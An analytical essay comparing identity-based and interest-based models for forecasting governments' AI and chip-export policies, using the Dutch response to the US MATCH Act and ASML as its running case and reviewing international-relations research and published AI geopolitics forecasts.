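# Predicting States' AI Policies from Identity or from Interests

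## Two ways of predicting what a state will do

Governments decide who may buy the chips that run artificial intelligence, which AI agreements to sign and which technology alliances to join. Officials, companies and researchers try to forecast those decisions, often using one of two kinds of model. An identity-based model predicts a state's policy from what kind of state it is: its regime type, ideology, civilization or membership of a camp. The category the forecaster assigns, such as "democracy" or "ally", is called the label. An interest-based model predicts a state's policy from what it stands to gain or lose: security, revenue, supply, technology and bargaining power. International relations scholars were debating both approaches long before anyone applied them to AI.

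In early December 2026, it was still an open question whether the Netherlands, an American treaty ally through NATO, would place further limits on the sale of chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would force a decision. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill targets immersion DUV machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light and are a generation behind ASML's best, along with support for machines already in China. It would give allies 150 days to align their rules.

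A forecaster who works from identity looks at each state's political system and alliances. The Netherlands and the United States are both liberal democracies and NATO members, and China is a one-party state. Democratic allies tend to stand together against an authoritarian rival, so the forecaster predicts that the Netherlands will side with the United States against China. The forecaster would predict nearly the same for Japan without knowing anything about Japanese industry.

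A forecaster who works from interests looks at ASML's order book. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which is a good reason to expect the Dutch government to refuse. But Washington can retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the Dutch rely on American military protection. The forecaster therefore expects the government to keep refusing for as long as that harms its interests less than complying would.

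So far the Netherlands has held out. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government considers the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have reasons to emphasize quarrels among American allies, but Stanciuc also reports Dutch opposition. Neither report settles the question, because a government that expects to give way may still object loudly to get better terms.

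### Chips, toolmakers and licences

Advanced AI chips carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. The processing power they supply, known as compute, limits how large an AI model a developer can train and how many people can use it. The leading developers need hundreds of thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The factories depend on machines from ASML, from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from American firms such as Applied Materials. A government that has one of these companies in its country can therefore block or delay supplies to buyers anywhere in the world. It usually does this with export controls, which are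 legal rules requiring a government licence before listed goods or technology go abroad. The exporter's application names the buyer and the intended use, and officials grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS also claims authority over some foreign products that contain American technology or depend on it, and Dutch ministers object to the MATCH Act for this kind of reach.

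### Forecasts from identity

Regime type is the most familiar label. Doyle's *Liberal internationalism*, which builds on Immanuel Kant, argues that liberal states have kept a "separate peace" among themselves for almost two hundred years while fighting many wars against other kinds of state. One of Doyle's examples is Italy, the liberal member of the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria, which declined to fight beside its allies in 1914 and then joined Britain and France. Doyle attributes the pattern partly to how citizens of liberal states perceive other governments. They presume that states resting on consent are just and deserve accommodation, and that a government that represses its own people is likely to be an aggressor abroad. Doyle adds that either presumption may be self-fulfilling.

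Doyle also argues that the separate peace is the political foundation of NATO and of the American alliance with Japan, and that this foundation appears "impervious to economic competition". Although this comes close to a forecast about ASML, applying it there is a stretch because the evidence concerns war. A government could rule out ever fighting an ally and still decline to give up $9 billion in sales for that ally.

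*The Clash of Civilizations?* (Huntington, 1993) predicts what states will do from their culture instead of their regime. It divides the world into seven or eight civilizations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. Huntington wrote that people could change sides in the Cold War, but that in conflicts between civilizations the question is "What are you?", and nobody can change the answer. He therefore expected governments to support others of the same civilization, a tendency he called the "kin-country" syndrome.

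Doyle and Huntington would give the same answer about the Netherlands, but they diverge further along the chip supply chain. Doyle counts Japan among the liberal powers. For Huntington it is a civilization of one country, with no kin to rally to. Taiwan is a democracy today, yet Huntington thought that a common culture was drawing it closer to mainland China. A forecaster who announces a prediction "from identity" has to specify which identity, and for the country that makes most of the world's best chips the choice reverses the answer. (Scholars have since tested both theories statistically, with results that belong to the record before AI.)

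Constructivism deals with how states understand themselves and one another, which is harder to observe than regime type or civilization. Wendt writes in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, the best-known statement of the school, that "identities are the basis of interests." On this view, a state's officials work out what it wants while deciding what sort of situation it is in and what role it has there, rather than carrying a fixed list of wants from one situation to the next. Similarly, a professor has an "interest" in research because research is part of being a professor.

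*Constructing International Politics* (Wendt 1995) gives the standard illustration. Five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. Counting warheads would therefore rank the two threats in the wrong order. Wendt concludes that material capabilities explain nothing until one knows the shared understandings around them. Those understandings last only as long as states act on them, so Wendt could say that the Cold War was over once the great powers stopped behaving as enemies.

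This supports the identity model, since friendship makes the British weapons harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with fixed labels. A constructivist would ask how Dutch officials see China and the United States this year, and would expect the answer to change if Washington began to treat its allies as opponents. Wendt also rejects the contest between identity and interest. He thinks it is wrong to ask when ideas matter as opposed to power and interest, because interests have no effect apart from the ideas that make them interests.

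Wendt may well be right about where interests come from, but a forecaster doesn't need to know their origin. The Netherlands already has a stake in ASML's revenue, and a forecaster can ask whether knowing the country's identity label improves a prediction that takes this revenue into account. Wendt's objection is harder to answer when the interest is security, because nobody can work out whose weapons or chips are dangerous without some judgement about who is a friend.

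### Forecasts from interest

Realists treat security and power as the interests that govern the rest. Morgenthau, in *A Realist Theory of International Politics*, assumed that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power", and believed that this lets an outside observer anticipate their moves. The observer imagines being the official who faces the problem, lists the rational courses open to that official, works out which one the official is likely to take, and then checks the result against the facts. Morgenthau warned against deducing a government's foreign policy from its political sympathies, and cited American policy in the Cold War as a cautionary case. Because Washington opposed communism indiscriminately, it failed to see how divided the communist states were and backed governments merely because they were anti-communist.

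Morgenthau conceded that personality, prejudice and, in democracies, popular emotion divert actual policy from its rational course. Allowing for that, a realist can predict a yes from the Netherlands more readily than one might expect, because a small state that depends on American protection has reason to keep the United States content, whatever it thinks of China.

Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* starts instead with groups inside the country. Each state represents some part of its society and wants what those groups want. In the commercial version of this theory, what they want depends on markets. The more a powerful private group earns from trade across a border, the harder it presses its government to allow that trade. Industries that would lose from foreign competition press for protection, so the theory does not predict free trade everywhere. Moravcsik adds that people on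 average defend what they already have more strongly than they pursue new gains. If so, a ban on servicing machines that ASML has already sold in China should meet stiffer resistance than a ban on a product it has yet to offer there. On commercial grounds alone, the theory predicts that the Netherlands would not adopt the servicing ban.

Moravcsik's "republican" version, more plainly called "domestic", concerns whose interests count. Its simplest prediction is that policy tends to favour the governing coalition and the strongest groups at home. It also allows for divisions within the state. Ministries, courts and regulators may each run a partly independent foreign policy on behalf of different constituencies, and leaders have their own careers to protect. ASML is the most valuable listed company in the Netherlands, so any Dutch cabinet will listen to it. A Dutch intelligence service worried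 about Chinese weapons has no revenue to protect and will give the same cabinet different advice.

The interest model has more inputs than the identity model, and the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each. Two people who both forecast from interest can therefore disagree about the Netherlands, one expecting it to defer to Washington and the other expecting it to side with ASML. The freedom to choose the weights is useful, but it also makes the model easy to abuse.

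### Why the two models often agree

Labels and interests tend to go together. If Doyle is right, the main American alliances rest on shared liberalism, and once formed they serve their members' interests by providing protection and easing trade. Kant likewise expected commerce among republics to give each of them a material reason to stay on good terms. A democracy allied to the United States therefore usually also gains from cooperating with it. This makes the two methods of prediction hard to compare, because a case helps distinguish them only to the extent that their probabilities differ. If both forecasters put the chance of a Dutch restriction at 80 per cent and the Netherlands imposes one, the result doesn't show which method is better.

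Predictions from identity and from interests should differ in three cases. States with the same label may act differently, as when two democratic allies receive the same American request and only the one with little to lose in China agrees. States with different labels may act alike, as when an elected government and a monarchy accept the same conditions to obtain the same chips. A state may also change its policy while its label stays the same. The third case is probably the most informative, because an unchanged label cannot explain the change in policy, and comparing a country with itself holds its culture, geography and constitution constant.

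This evidence supports the interest model only if the states' interests differed, matched or shifted as their policies did. If two allies with equal stakes in the Chinese market had adopted different policies, both models would have failed. If, among states with equal stakes, democracies had adopted one policy and autocracies another, the identity model would have predicted better. When a state's policy changes but its constitution and label do not, constructivists can answer that its view of its rival changed. That is a fair answer if someone can document the new view from before the policy changed.

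### What counts as a fair test

Both models are easy to defend after the event, whatever the state did. If the Dutch government gives way, an interest theorist can explain that it valued American goodwill, and if it holds out, that it valued ASML's revenue. An identity theorist can say that the Dutch were loyal allies in the first case and that they saw themselves as Europeans first in the second. A defender of Huntington's scheme can also excuse a failed prediction by calling the country "torn", Huntington's term for countries such as Turkey, Mexico and Russia that are divided over which civilization they belong to. Wendt made a similar criticism of realists, arguing that those who treat every instance of power politics as proof of their theory end up with the tautology "that war makes realism true".

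Each prediction must rest on what a forecaster could have known before the decision. The interest model therefore needs a measure of interest that was available by then, such as the share of a firm's sales made in China. The identity model needs a label that somebody had already assigned, such as membership of a treaty or a published democracy rating.

Moravcsik's distinction between preferences and strategies helps in applying the rule. States have preferences before they start to bargain, while their demands and positions are moves in the bargaining. ASML's exposure to China therefore qualifies as an advance indicator, and Jetten's remark about the bill does not. The official Dutch reasons, which IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives as sovereignty and economic risk, would be a poor guide in any case. "Sovereignty" could mean national self-image or bargaining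 power, depending on which theory one wants to defend. The rule also counts against work on the identity side, such as Zhang's *National Identity and Strategic Competition*, whose American and Chinese documents date from the same years as the policies they are meant to explain.

A forecast can follow the rule and still be wrong. Huntington wrote in 1993 that, if civilization is what counts, violence between Russians and Ukrainians should be unlikely, since both peoples are Slavic and mainly Orthodox. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

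To compare forecasts one also needs a common measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the identity forecaster gives a Dutch restriction a probability of 0.8, the interest forecaster gives it 0.3 (both numbers are invented), and no restriction follows by the agreed date:

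- Identity: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64
- Interest: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

If the restriction had come, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.49. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score far more than cautious ones. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 0.5 to every question, so a model that averages above 0.25 is worse than no model. The average becomes informative only over a number of decisions, because a lucky guess can score as well as a good method on a single question.

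## How the two approaches performed before AI

Huntington's civilizations are the easiest label to test on a large scale, because he assigned nearly every country to one. Political scientists usually list every pair of countries in every year, mark the pairs that came into conflict that year, and check whether pairs from different civilizations did so more often. Each entry, such as India and Pakistan in 1965, is called a pair-year.

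*Identity and Conflict* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2006) found that militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, were less likely between countries of different civilizations than between countries of the same one. A dispute occurred in 0.40 per cent of the mixed pair-years and in 1.21 per cent of those within a civilization. Leaving out the peaceful pairs can reverse this result. Mixed pairs accounted for 63 per cent of disputes, which would seem to support Huntington, but they also made up 84 per cent of all pair-years.

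This doesn't show that a common culture makes countries fight, because countries of the same civilization are often neighbours, and neighbours have more to quarrel over. Researchers therefore use regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others (the controls) constant. Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, did this for the decades after 1950. Henderson and Tucker (2001), in *Clear and Present Strangers*, studied only wars, going back to 1816, while Chiozza (2002), in *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?*, included crises that never turned violent.

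| Study | Years | Conflicts counted | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russett and colleagues | 1950–92 | Militarized disputes | Borders, alliances, relative power, democracy, economic interdependence | Mixed pairs no more likely to have a dispute |
| Henderson and Tucker | 1816–1992 | Wars between states | Earlier conflict between the pair, among others | No link after 1945; before that, more war within civilizations |
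| Chiozza | 1946–97 | Disputes, including non-violent ones | Borders, distance, regime type, modernization, Cold War bloc, military balance, major powers | Mixed pairs no more likely to have a dispute |
| Gartzke and Gleditsch | 1950–2001 | Militarized disputes | Borders, distance, democracy, income, trade, relative power, major powers, alliances | Fewer disputes with a shared religion, more with a shared language or ethnic group |

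### Civilizations and conflict

Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied to Russett and colleagues that the Cold War made up well over 90 per cent of the years they had studied, while his thesis concerned the world after it. The objection is fair and also weakens Henderson and Tucker's test. Their post-Cold War period runs only from 1989 to 1992, and four years contain so few wars that the test could easily miss a real effect.

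But later data have not strengthened the thesis. Chiozza found no support for it in the first eight years after the Cold War. Gartzke and Gleditsch estimated the yearly chance of a new dispute between two neighbours after 1992, with other characteristics set at typical values. The chance was 1.3 per cent for a Christian and a Muslim state, the same for two Christian states, and 3.2 per cent for two Muslim states. The Christian–Muslim figure had risen to 3.1 per cent between 1986 and 1991, around the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

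Huntington also complained that the tests left out armed groups, which have done most of the fighting since the Cold War. *The Clash of Civilizations? Statistical Evidence from Armed Conflicts* (Che 2019) added them for the years 1989 to 2015 and found no significant effect of civilization. But it included only opponents who had already fought, and only the years between their first and last serious violence. The test therefore compares years of fighting with lulls within a conflict, and has little bearing on whether differences in civilization start conflicts.

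Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2010), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Apart?*, tried two changes that might have favoured Huntington. When they counted only wars in Chiozza's data, mixed pairs still fought less. They then extended the period to 2005 and counted every member of a military coalition as a belligerent, so that the 1991 Gulf War was no longer just the United States against Iraq. Mixed pairs made up 64 per cent of the warring pairs, compared with 55 per cent of the disputing pairs in Chiozza's data. This is still below what chance would give, because mixed pairs are more than four-fifths of all pairs.

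The evidence is mixed. *Clash of Civilizations* (Gokmen 2011, preliminary draft) estimated that belonging to different civilizations lowered two states' probability of conflict by 25.7 percentage points during the Cold War and raised it by 71.2 points afterwards. Huntington predicted a reversal at that date. However, an effect of 71 points is hard to reconcile with how rare disputes are, since on average only about half of one per cent of pairs of states have one in a given year. In Gokmen's raw counts, the share of disputes that were between states of different civilizations instead fell from 65 per cent during the Cold War to 60 per cent after it.

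Bove and Gokmen (2017), in *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, make a better case by replacing civilizations with graded measures of culture, such as how many grammatical and other features two languages share, or how far apart two populations are in surveys of values. They argue that a yes-or-no label throws away most of the information about culture. Culturally distant countries fought more on all five of their measures, though not every estimate was statistically significant. They estimate that a barrier between widely spoken languages raises the probability of conflict by about 65 per cent of its average. If the average is half of one per cent a year, that moves a typical pair to a little over 0.8 per cent. The effect may be real, but it would seldom change a forecast about a particular pair. One of the five measures also relies on survey answers collected between 1998 and 2006,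 when the conflict data were ending or had already ended, so a forecaster could not have had them for most of the period.

Gartzke and Gleditsch doubted Huntington's categories. They suspected that he separated Orthodox from Western Christians because of the recent wars in the Balkans, which would mean that the label was based on the kind of conflict it was supposed to predict. He also counts both Catholics and Protestants as Western, though they fought each other for generations in Europe. Gartzke and Gleditsch instead used reference works to identify the largest religious, linguistic and ethnic groups in each country, and compared those. A shared religion cut the odds of a dispute by about a third, while a shared language raised them by about half and a shared ethnic group by more than a third. A shared border raised them nearly eightfold, so borders alone would probably have predicted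 disputes better than culture alone.

Gartzke and Gleditsch did find one form of identity that matters a good deal. If the largest group in one country is the second largest in its neighbour by religion, language and ethnicity, all three, the estimated chance of a dispute between them after 1992 rises from 1.5 to 5.6 per cent. A government may want to protect its kin abroad or claim the land they live on. The outcome still depends on what governments choose to do. Gartzke and Gleditsch cite the Albanian revolt in Macedonia, which stopped short of a major war partly because Albania declined to support the rebels.

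### Regime type, alliances and the democratic peace

Labels have predicted alliances better than disputes. Russett and colleagues found civilizations nearly useless for predicting disputes but helpful for predicting alliances. Regime type also helps to predict alliances. Siverson and Emmons (1991), in *Birds of a Feather*, compared the alliances democracies made with the number expected if they had chosen partners at random. Between 1946 and 1965, democracies allied with one another much more often than this. Between the world wars they started with the same tendency, but let those alliances lapse and looked for other kinds of partner.

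Lai and Reiter (2000), in *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992*, found that after 1945 states with similar regimes were more likely to ally, but two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies. The results for the interest model were mixed. Threats affected alliances, as did a common culture, but trade, which Moravcsik's theory would lead one to check first, did not. Most of the evidence that regime type matters comes from the Cold War, when Western Europe's democracies all faced the same Soviet army, so an interest-based forecaster would have predicted many of the same alliances.

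The democratic peace is the strongest result for any label. Gartzke and Gleditsch's first model scores democracy on a 21-point scale and gives each pair of countries the score of its less democratic member. The odds of a dispute are about 60 per cent lower for a pair at the top of the scale than for a pair at the bottom, with borders, power, trade and alliances held constant. Most researchers agree that democracies have seldom fought each other, but they disagree about why, and the reason affects how long a forecaster can rely on the pattern.

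Farber and Gowa (1995), in *Polities and Peace*, found no significant difference before 1914 between the rate of war among democracies and the rate among other pairs of states. The difference appeared only after 1945. They concluded that democracies kept the peace with each other during the Cold War because they had a common enemy. If they are right, the label "democracy" predicted peace because it stood in for a shared interest, and it should predict peace less well when that interest fades.

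Gartzke (1998), in *Kant We All Just Get Along?*, tested a similar idea with votes in the United Nations General Assembly from 1950 to 1985, measuring two states' "affinity" by how often they voted alike. Affinity explained much of the peace that others had credited to democracy. On this account, democracies rarely fight because they rarely disagree about anything worth fighting over, so their constitutions need not restrain them.

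John Oneal and Bruce Russett, the leading defenders of the democratic peace, objected that democracy is one of the reasons states vote alike. They showed that democracy, trade and their other variables account for 42 per cent of the variation in affinity. Controlling for affinity would therefore hide part of democracy's effect, just as a study of exercise and heart disease would understate the benefit of exercise if it compared only people of the same weight.

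Gartzke (2000), in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, answered the objection by predicting each pair's affinity from Oneal and Russett's variables and keeping only the part those variables could not explain. That part still predicted which pairs would stay out of disputes. Gartzke also found that a similar set of variables predicted democracy about as well as it predicted affinity, so the objection could apply to either.

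This shows that voting patterns contain information that regime type lacks. It doesn't show that regime type adds nothing once the votes are known, although Gartzke found its effect fragile. When he and Gleditsch later added affinity to their model, affinity strongly predicted peace, but the coefficient for democracy hardly changed (from −0.041 to −0.044) and remained significant. The pacifying effect of a shared Christian or atheist majority disappeared. Regime type therefore seems worth including in a forecast alongside a measure of interests, but religion mostly doesn't.

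### Reading positions from UN votes

Affinity has a technical flaw, since it depends on what the Assembly happens to vote on. If one year's agenda is mostly about decolonization and the next year's mostly about disarmament, two states can seem to drift apart although neither has changed its mind. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, separate the two kinds of change. They place every state on a single line each year and estimate, for every resolution, where along the line the votes divide. In its basic form the calculation is

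z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the state's position that year, β is how sharply the resolution separates states along the line, and ε is chance. A state votes one way if its z is below the resolution's lower cut-off, votes the other way if its z is above the upper cut-off, and abstains if its z is in between. The researchers look for the positions and cut-offs that best fit all the recorded votes.

That would still leave the agenda problem, because positions from different years would lie on different scales. To solve this, Bailey and colleagues hold β and the cut-offs fixed for the many resolutions that the Assembly passes repeatedly in almost the same words. When a state moves from a yes to an abstention on one of these resolutions, they can attribute the move to the state. The resulting line runs roughly from support for the American-led liberal order to opposition to it.

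A government's position on the line is a good advance indicator, since anyone can look up last year's votes, but it is much weaker evidence of motive. A government may vote with Washington because it shares American values, because it wants aid, or because it fears a neighbour. Gartzke accepts that votes are an imperfect guide to preferences, just as a person who prefers Ferraris may drive a Ford because it costs less. On that reasoning, votes are better evidence than alliances, because voting requires little of a government and so the burden distorts its choice less.

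But a vote that requires no sacrifice gives little indication of what a government will give up, which is what a forecaster usually wants to know. The votes also make it hard to compare the two models. Researchers on the interest side treat similar votes as signs of similar interests, but a constructivist could just as reasonably treat them as signs of a shared identity. If UN positions improve a forecast, neither side can claim the improvement without further evidence about why the states voted as they did.

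### Weighing the actors

The findings so far describe patterns in past events, and researchers found them by fitting equations to those same events. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, developed a method for forecasting particular decisions before they happen. The forecaster lists everyone with influence over the decision and puts the possible outcomes on a scale, often from 0 to 100. The forecaster then gives each actor three numbers: the position it favours, its capability (how much influence it could exert) and its salience (how much it cares about this issue compared with others). The numbers usually come from interviews with specialists on the country.

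In its simplest form, the forecast is the average of the positions, weighted by capability times salience:

forecast = sum of (capability × salience × position) ÷ sum of (capability × salience)

The Dutch decision on chipmaking machines can serve as an example. On a scale of possible decisions, 0 means no new limits, 50 means a ban on selling further immersion machines to China, and 100 means everything in the MATCH Act, including an end to servicing. The numbers below are invented.

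| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Dutch economic affairs ministry | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Dutch intelligence service | 70 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 21 |
| US government | 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | 64 |

The forecast is 64 ÷ 1.5, or about 43, which is slightly less than a ban on new sales. The United States is the most powerful of the four, but it has many other things to attend to, so it has no more weight than the Dutch intelligence service. If Washington makes the issue a priority and its salience rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its weight triples and the totals become 124 and 2.1. The forecast then rises 16 points to 59, even though nobody has changed position. The whole increase comes from salience, which is the hardest of the three numbers to look up.

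Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds bargaining. Each actor works out whether it would gain by challenging another, and actors facing a challenge they expect to lose shift their positions. The calculation repeats until further rounds no longer seem worthwhile.

The method belongs with the interest-based models because it explains outcomes by power and by what actors want, but it doesn't record why they want it. The intelligence service might favour restrictions because it fears Chinese weapons or because its officers think of the Netherlands as a loyal ally, and the entry in the table would be 70 either way. Specialists may also mistake an opening bid for a real position, since they learn what a ministry wants partly from what it says in negotiations.

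The CIA tried the method in the 1980s with a commercial version called Policon, and later had its own version, Factions. Stanley Feder, who worked on it at the agency, reported in *Factions and Policon* (1995) that its forecasts were accurate about 90 per cent of the time. People who promote the method often cite this figure, but less often mention that Feder reported about the same accuracy for the agency's traditional analysis. His case for the model was that its forecasts were more specific and hit the "bull's eye" twice as often. That is a real advantage, but the 90 per cent figure alone is weak evidence for the method if ordinary analysts could match it on the same kind of question.

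The European Union offered a more open test. Researchers interviewed specialists about 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals, recording what each member state, the Commission and the Parliament wanted and how much they cared. They compared the actual decisions with the predictions of competing models. Some models followed the EU's voting procedures in detail, and others simulated challenges or exchanges of support. In *Evaluating Political Decisionmaking Models*, a chapter of the team's book *The European Union Decides*, Achen (2006) found that simple averages of the actors' positions predicted the decisions as well as the elaborate models did.

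The averages used the same interviews as the bargaining models, so this result is not a defeat for interest-based forecasting. The useful part was evidently knowing who wanted what, and the bargaining theory added little. EU governments also expect to deal with each other for decades and dislike outvoting anyone, which favours compromise near the middle. An average may do worse when one side can refuse, or when the choice is yes or no.

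### Experts and role-play

Most forecasts of government policy come from people who use no formula. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts estimated the probability of events such as a government falling or a country's defence spending rising, and Tetlock scored their estimates against what happened. On average, the experts did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

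The experts' accuracy had little to do with their credentials or politics. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, where they knew enough to build a confident story. They were also quicker to excuse a miss with arguments such as that the prediction was nearly right or would come true later.

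Huntington's scheme and the belief that states always follow their interests are both clearly what Tetlock would call hedgehog ideas, because each relies on one big principle to explain many different events. Tetlock found that how experts reasoned affected their accuracy much more than whether they were realists. Predicting every Dutch decision from ASML's order book is therefore likely to run into the same trouble as predicting every one from NATO membership.

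A common remedy, recommended by Morgenthau and many negotiators, is to imagine the problem from the other side. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* (2011). They described nine real conflicts, from a nurses' pay dispute to a quarrel between states over river water, and offered several possible outcomes for each. They asked participants to think through how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. Students with no special training were right 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduate students, who served as the experts, were right 31 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

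Other groups of students role-played the conflicts. Each student took the part of one of the people involved and negotiated with the other side until they reached a decision. Those decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Role-playing probably helped because an outcome depends on a series of moves and replies, and one person thinking alone finds it hard to follow more than a few. Nine conflicts are a small sample, and 60 per cent still leaves many errors. But the players were novices working from short descriptions, so a ministry or a company could run the same exercise to forecast a decision, with one group playing ASML, another the Dutch cabinet and a third the US Commerce Department.

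## Published forecasts of AI blocs and AI rivalry

The best-known forecasts about AI and states have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Most were written by people arguing for a policy, who mix what they expect governments to do with what they want them to do. A writer who urges democracies to form a coalition hasn't made a wrong prediction if those democracies never form one.

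### Democracies against autocracies

In October 2020, Jared Cohen, then a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a group of twelve "techno-democracies" called the T-12. Their article appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, and CNAS published an extract (CNAS 2020). The twelve were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel and five European countries. They would share information about supply chains and agree on standards for technologies such as facial recognition. Later they might jointly control exports of chipmaking machines, although Cohen and Fontaine named the Netherlands only as a possible later member.

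All of this was advice; in 2020, Cohen and Fontaine saw democracies failing to act together. Washington had threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their mobile networks. Canada and South Korea were still considering Huawei equipment, and many governments pointed out that there was no cheap alternative that supplied everything. They predicted that technology would shift power towards autocracies if democracies kept going their separate ways.

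The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended a similar coalition in its 2021 final report. The report's chapter on alliances, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, warned that China was gaining leverage over countries that use its digital infrastructure. The chapter on export controls, *Technology Protection*, advised Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan towards refusing, by default, to license high-end lithography machines for China. These include the immersion machines that the MATCH Act now targets. The commission also wanted regular high-level talks with China, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

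Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made bolder predictions in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter on rivalry between states, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expected the Chinese Communist Party to make an all-out effort once it grasped the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. He predicted that China would build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal American algorithms.

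Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive lead by breaking it and each would fear that the other was about to. As stated, this argument would apply to any two rivals, so it is a forecast from interest. His fear of what would follow does depend on regime type, since a dictator with robot police and soldiers would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings. He proposed that an alliance of democracies get well ahead and impose safety rules on everyone else. Dubach reviewed the essay in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the technology forecasts were holding up and most of the political prescriptions were unfulfilled.

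In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recommended an "entente strategy" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a stronger army. The strategy sorts countries by regime type, but it relies on interests, since autocracies would have to be willing to change their constitutions for a good enough offer. Tegmark also appealed to interests when he argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

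Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling and cuts off China's access to foreign data centres. It also acts against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and Chinese AI firms compete for few customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". In the second, Washington fails to act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres spread, especially in poorer countries.

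Anthropic gives no probability for either future, so at most one can be tested, and only after Washington has acted or failed to act. The second future also relies on the interest model, because the countries that buy Chinese AI do so for its price.

### Why regime type might predict AI policy

Governments share secrets and coordinate licences more readily with partners they have worked with before. CNAS (2021), restating the T-12 proposal, called the members' record of trust and collaboration an advantage that autocracies lack. Shared law also helps, because if a company in a democracy misuses data, the people affected can sue and foreign customers can read the judgment.

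Governments that fear AI-enabled surveillance and repression have a further reason to keep chips from China, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Repression has always needed many police, informers and censors, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit, and points to the facial recognition and biometric data collection that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang.

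The most practical argument concerns the Chinese state's influence over private companies. NSCAI gave this influence as one reason Chinese surveillance and smart-city technology had spread to hundreds of cities. Anthropic uses its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an example. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack, and Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would have had first access to it.

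A government buying a foreign network or AI system can't inspect everything inside it, so it has to judge the country the supplier answers to. Regime type helps with that judgment, and forecasters who reason from interests should use it too. But regime type is much less useful for predicting whether a democracy will give up its own firms' sales to China.

A state can also change while its label stays the same. Povolny (2025) observed in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that the argument from legal redress weakens if an American president threatens to ignore the federal courts.

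### States that deal with both powers

Many governments would rather hedge, keeping useful ties with both rival powers, than choose between them. A government might buy American chips and Chinese telecoms equipment, for example. Hedging keeps prices down and leaves a second supplier if the first makes demands. An interest-based forecaster expects both democracies and autocracies to hedge until one power makes the harm of hedging outweigh its benefits.

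CFR's *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* argued that the T-12, as a small club of mostly Western democracies, would leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, whose choices will help or hinder China in their regions. Cohen and Fontaine had partly anticipated this problem by naming Brazil and Kenya as possible later members. But an invitation to join doesn't give either country a reason to turn down a cheap Chinese data centre.

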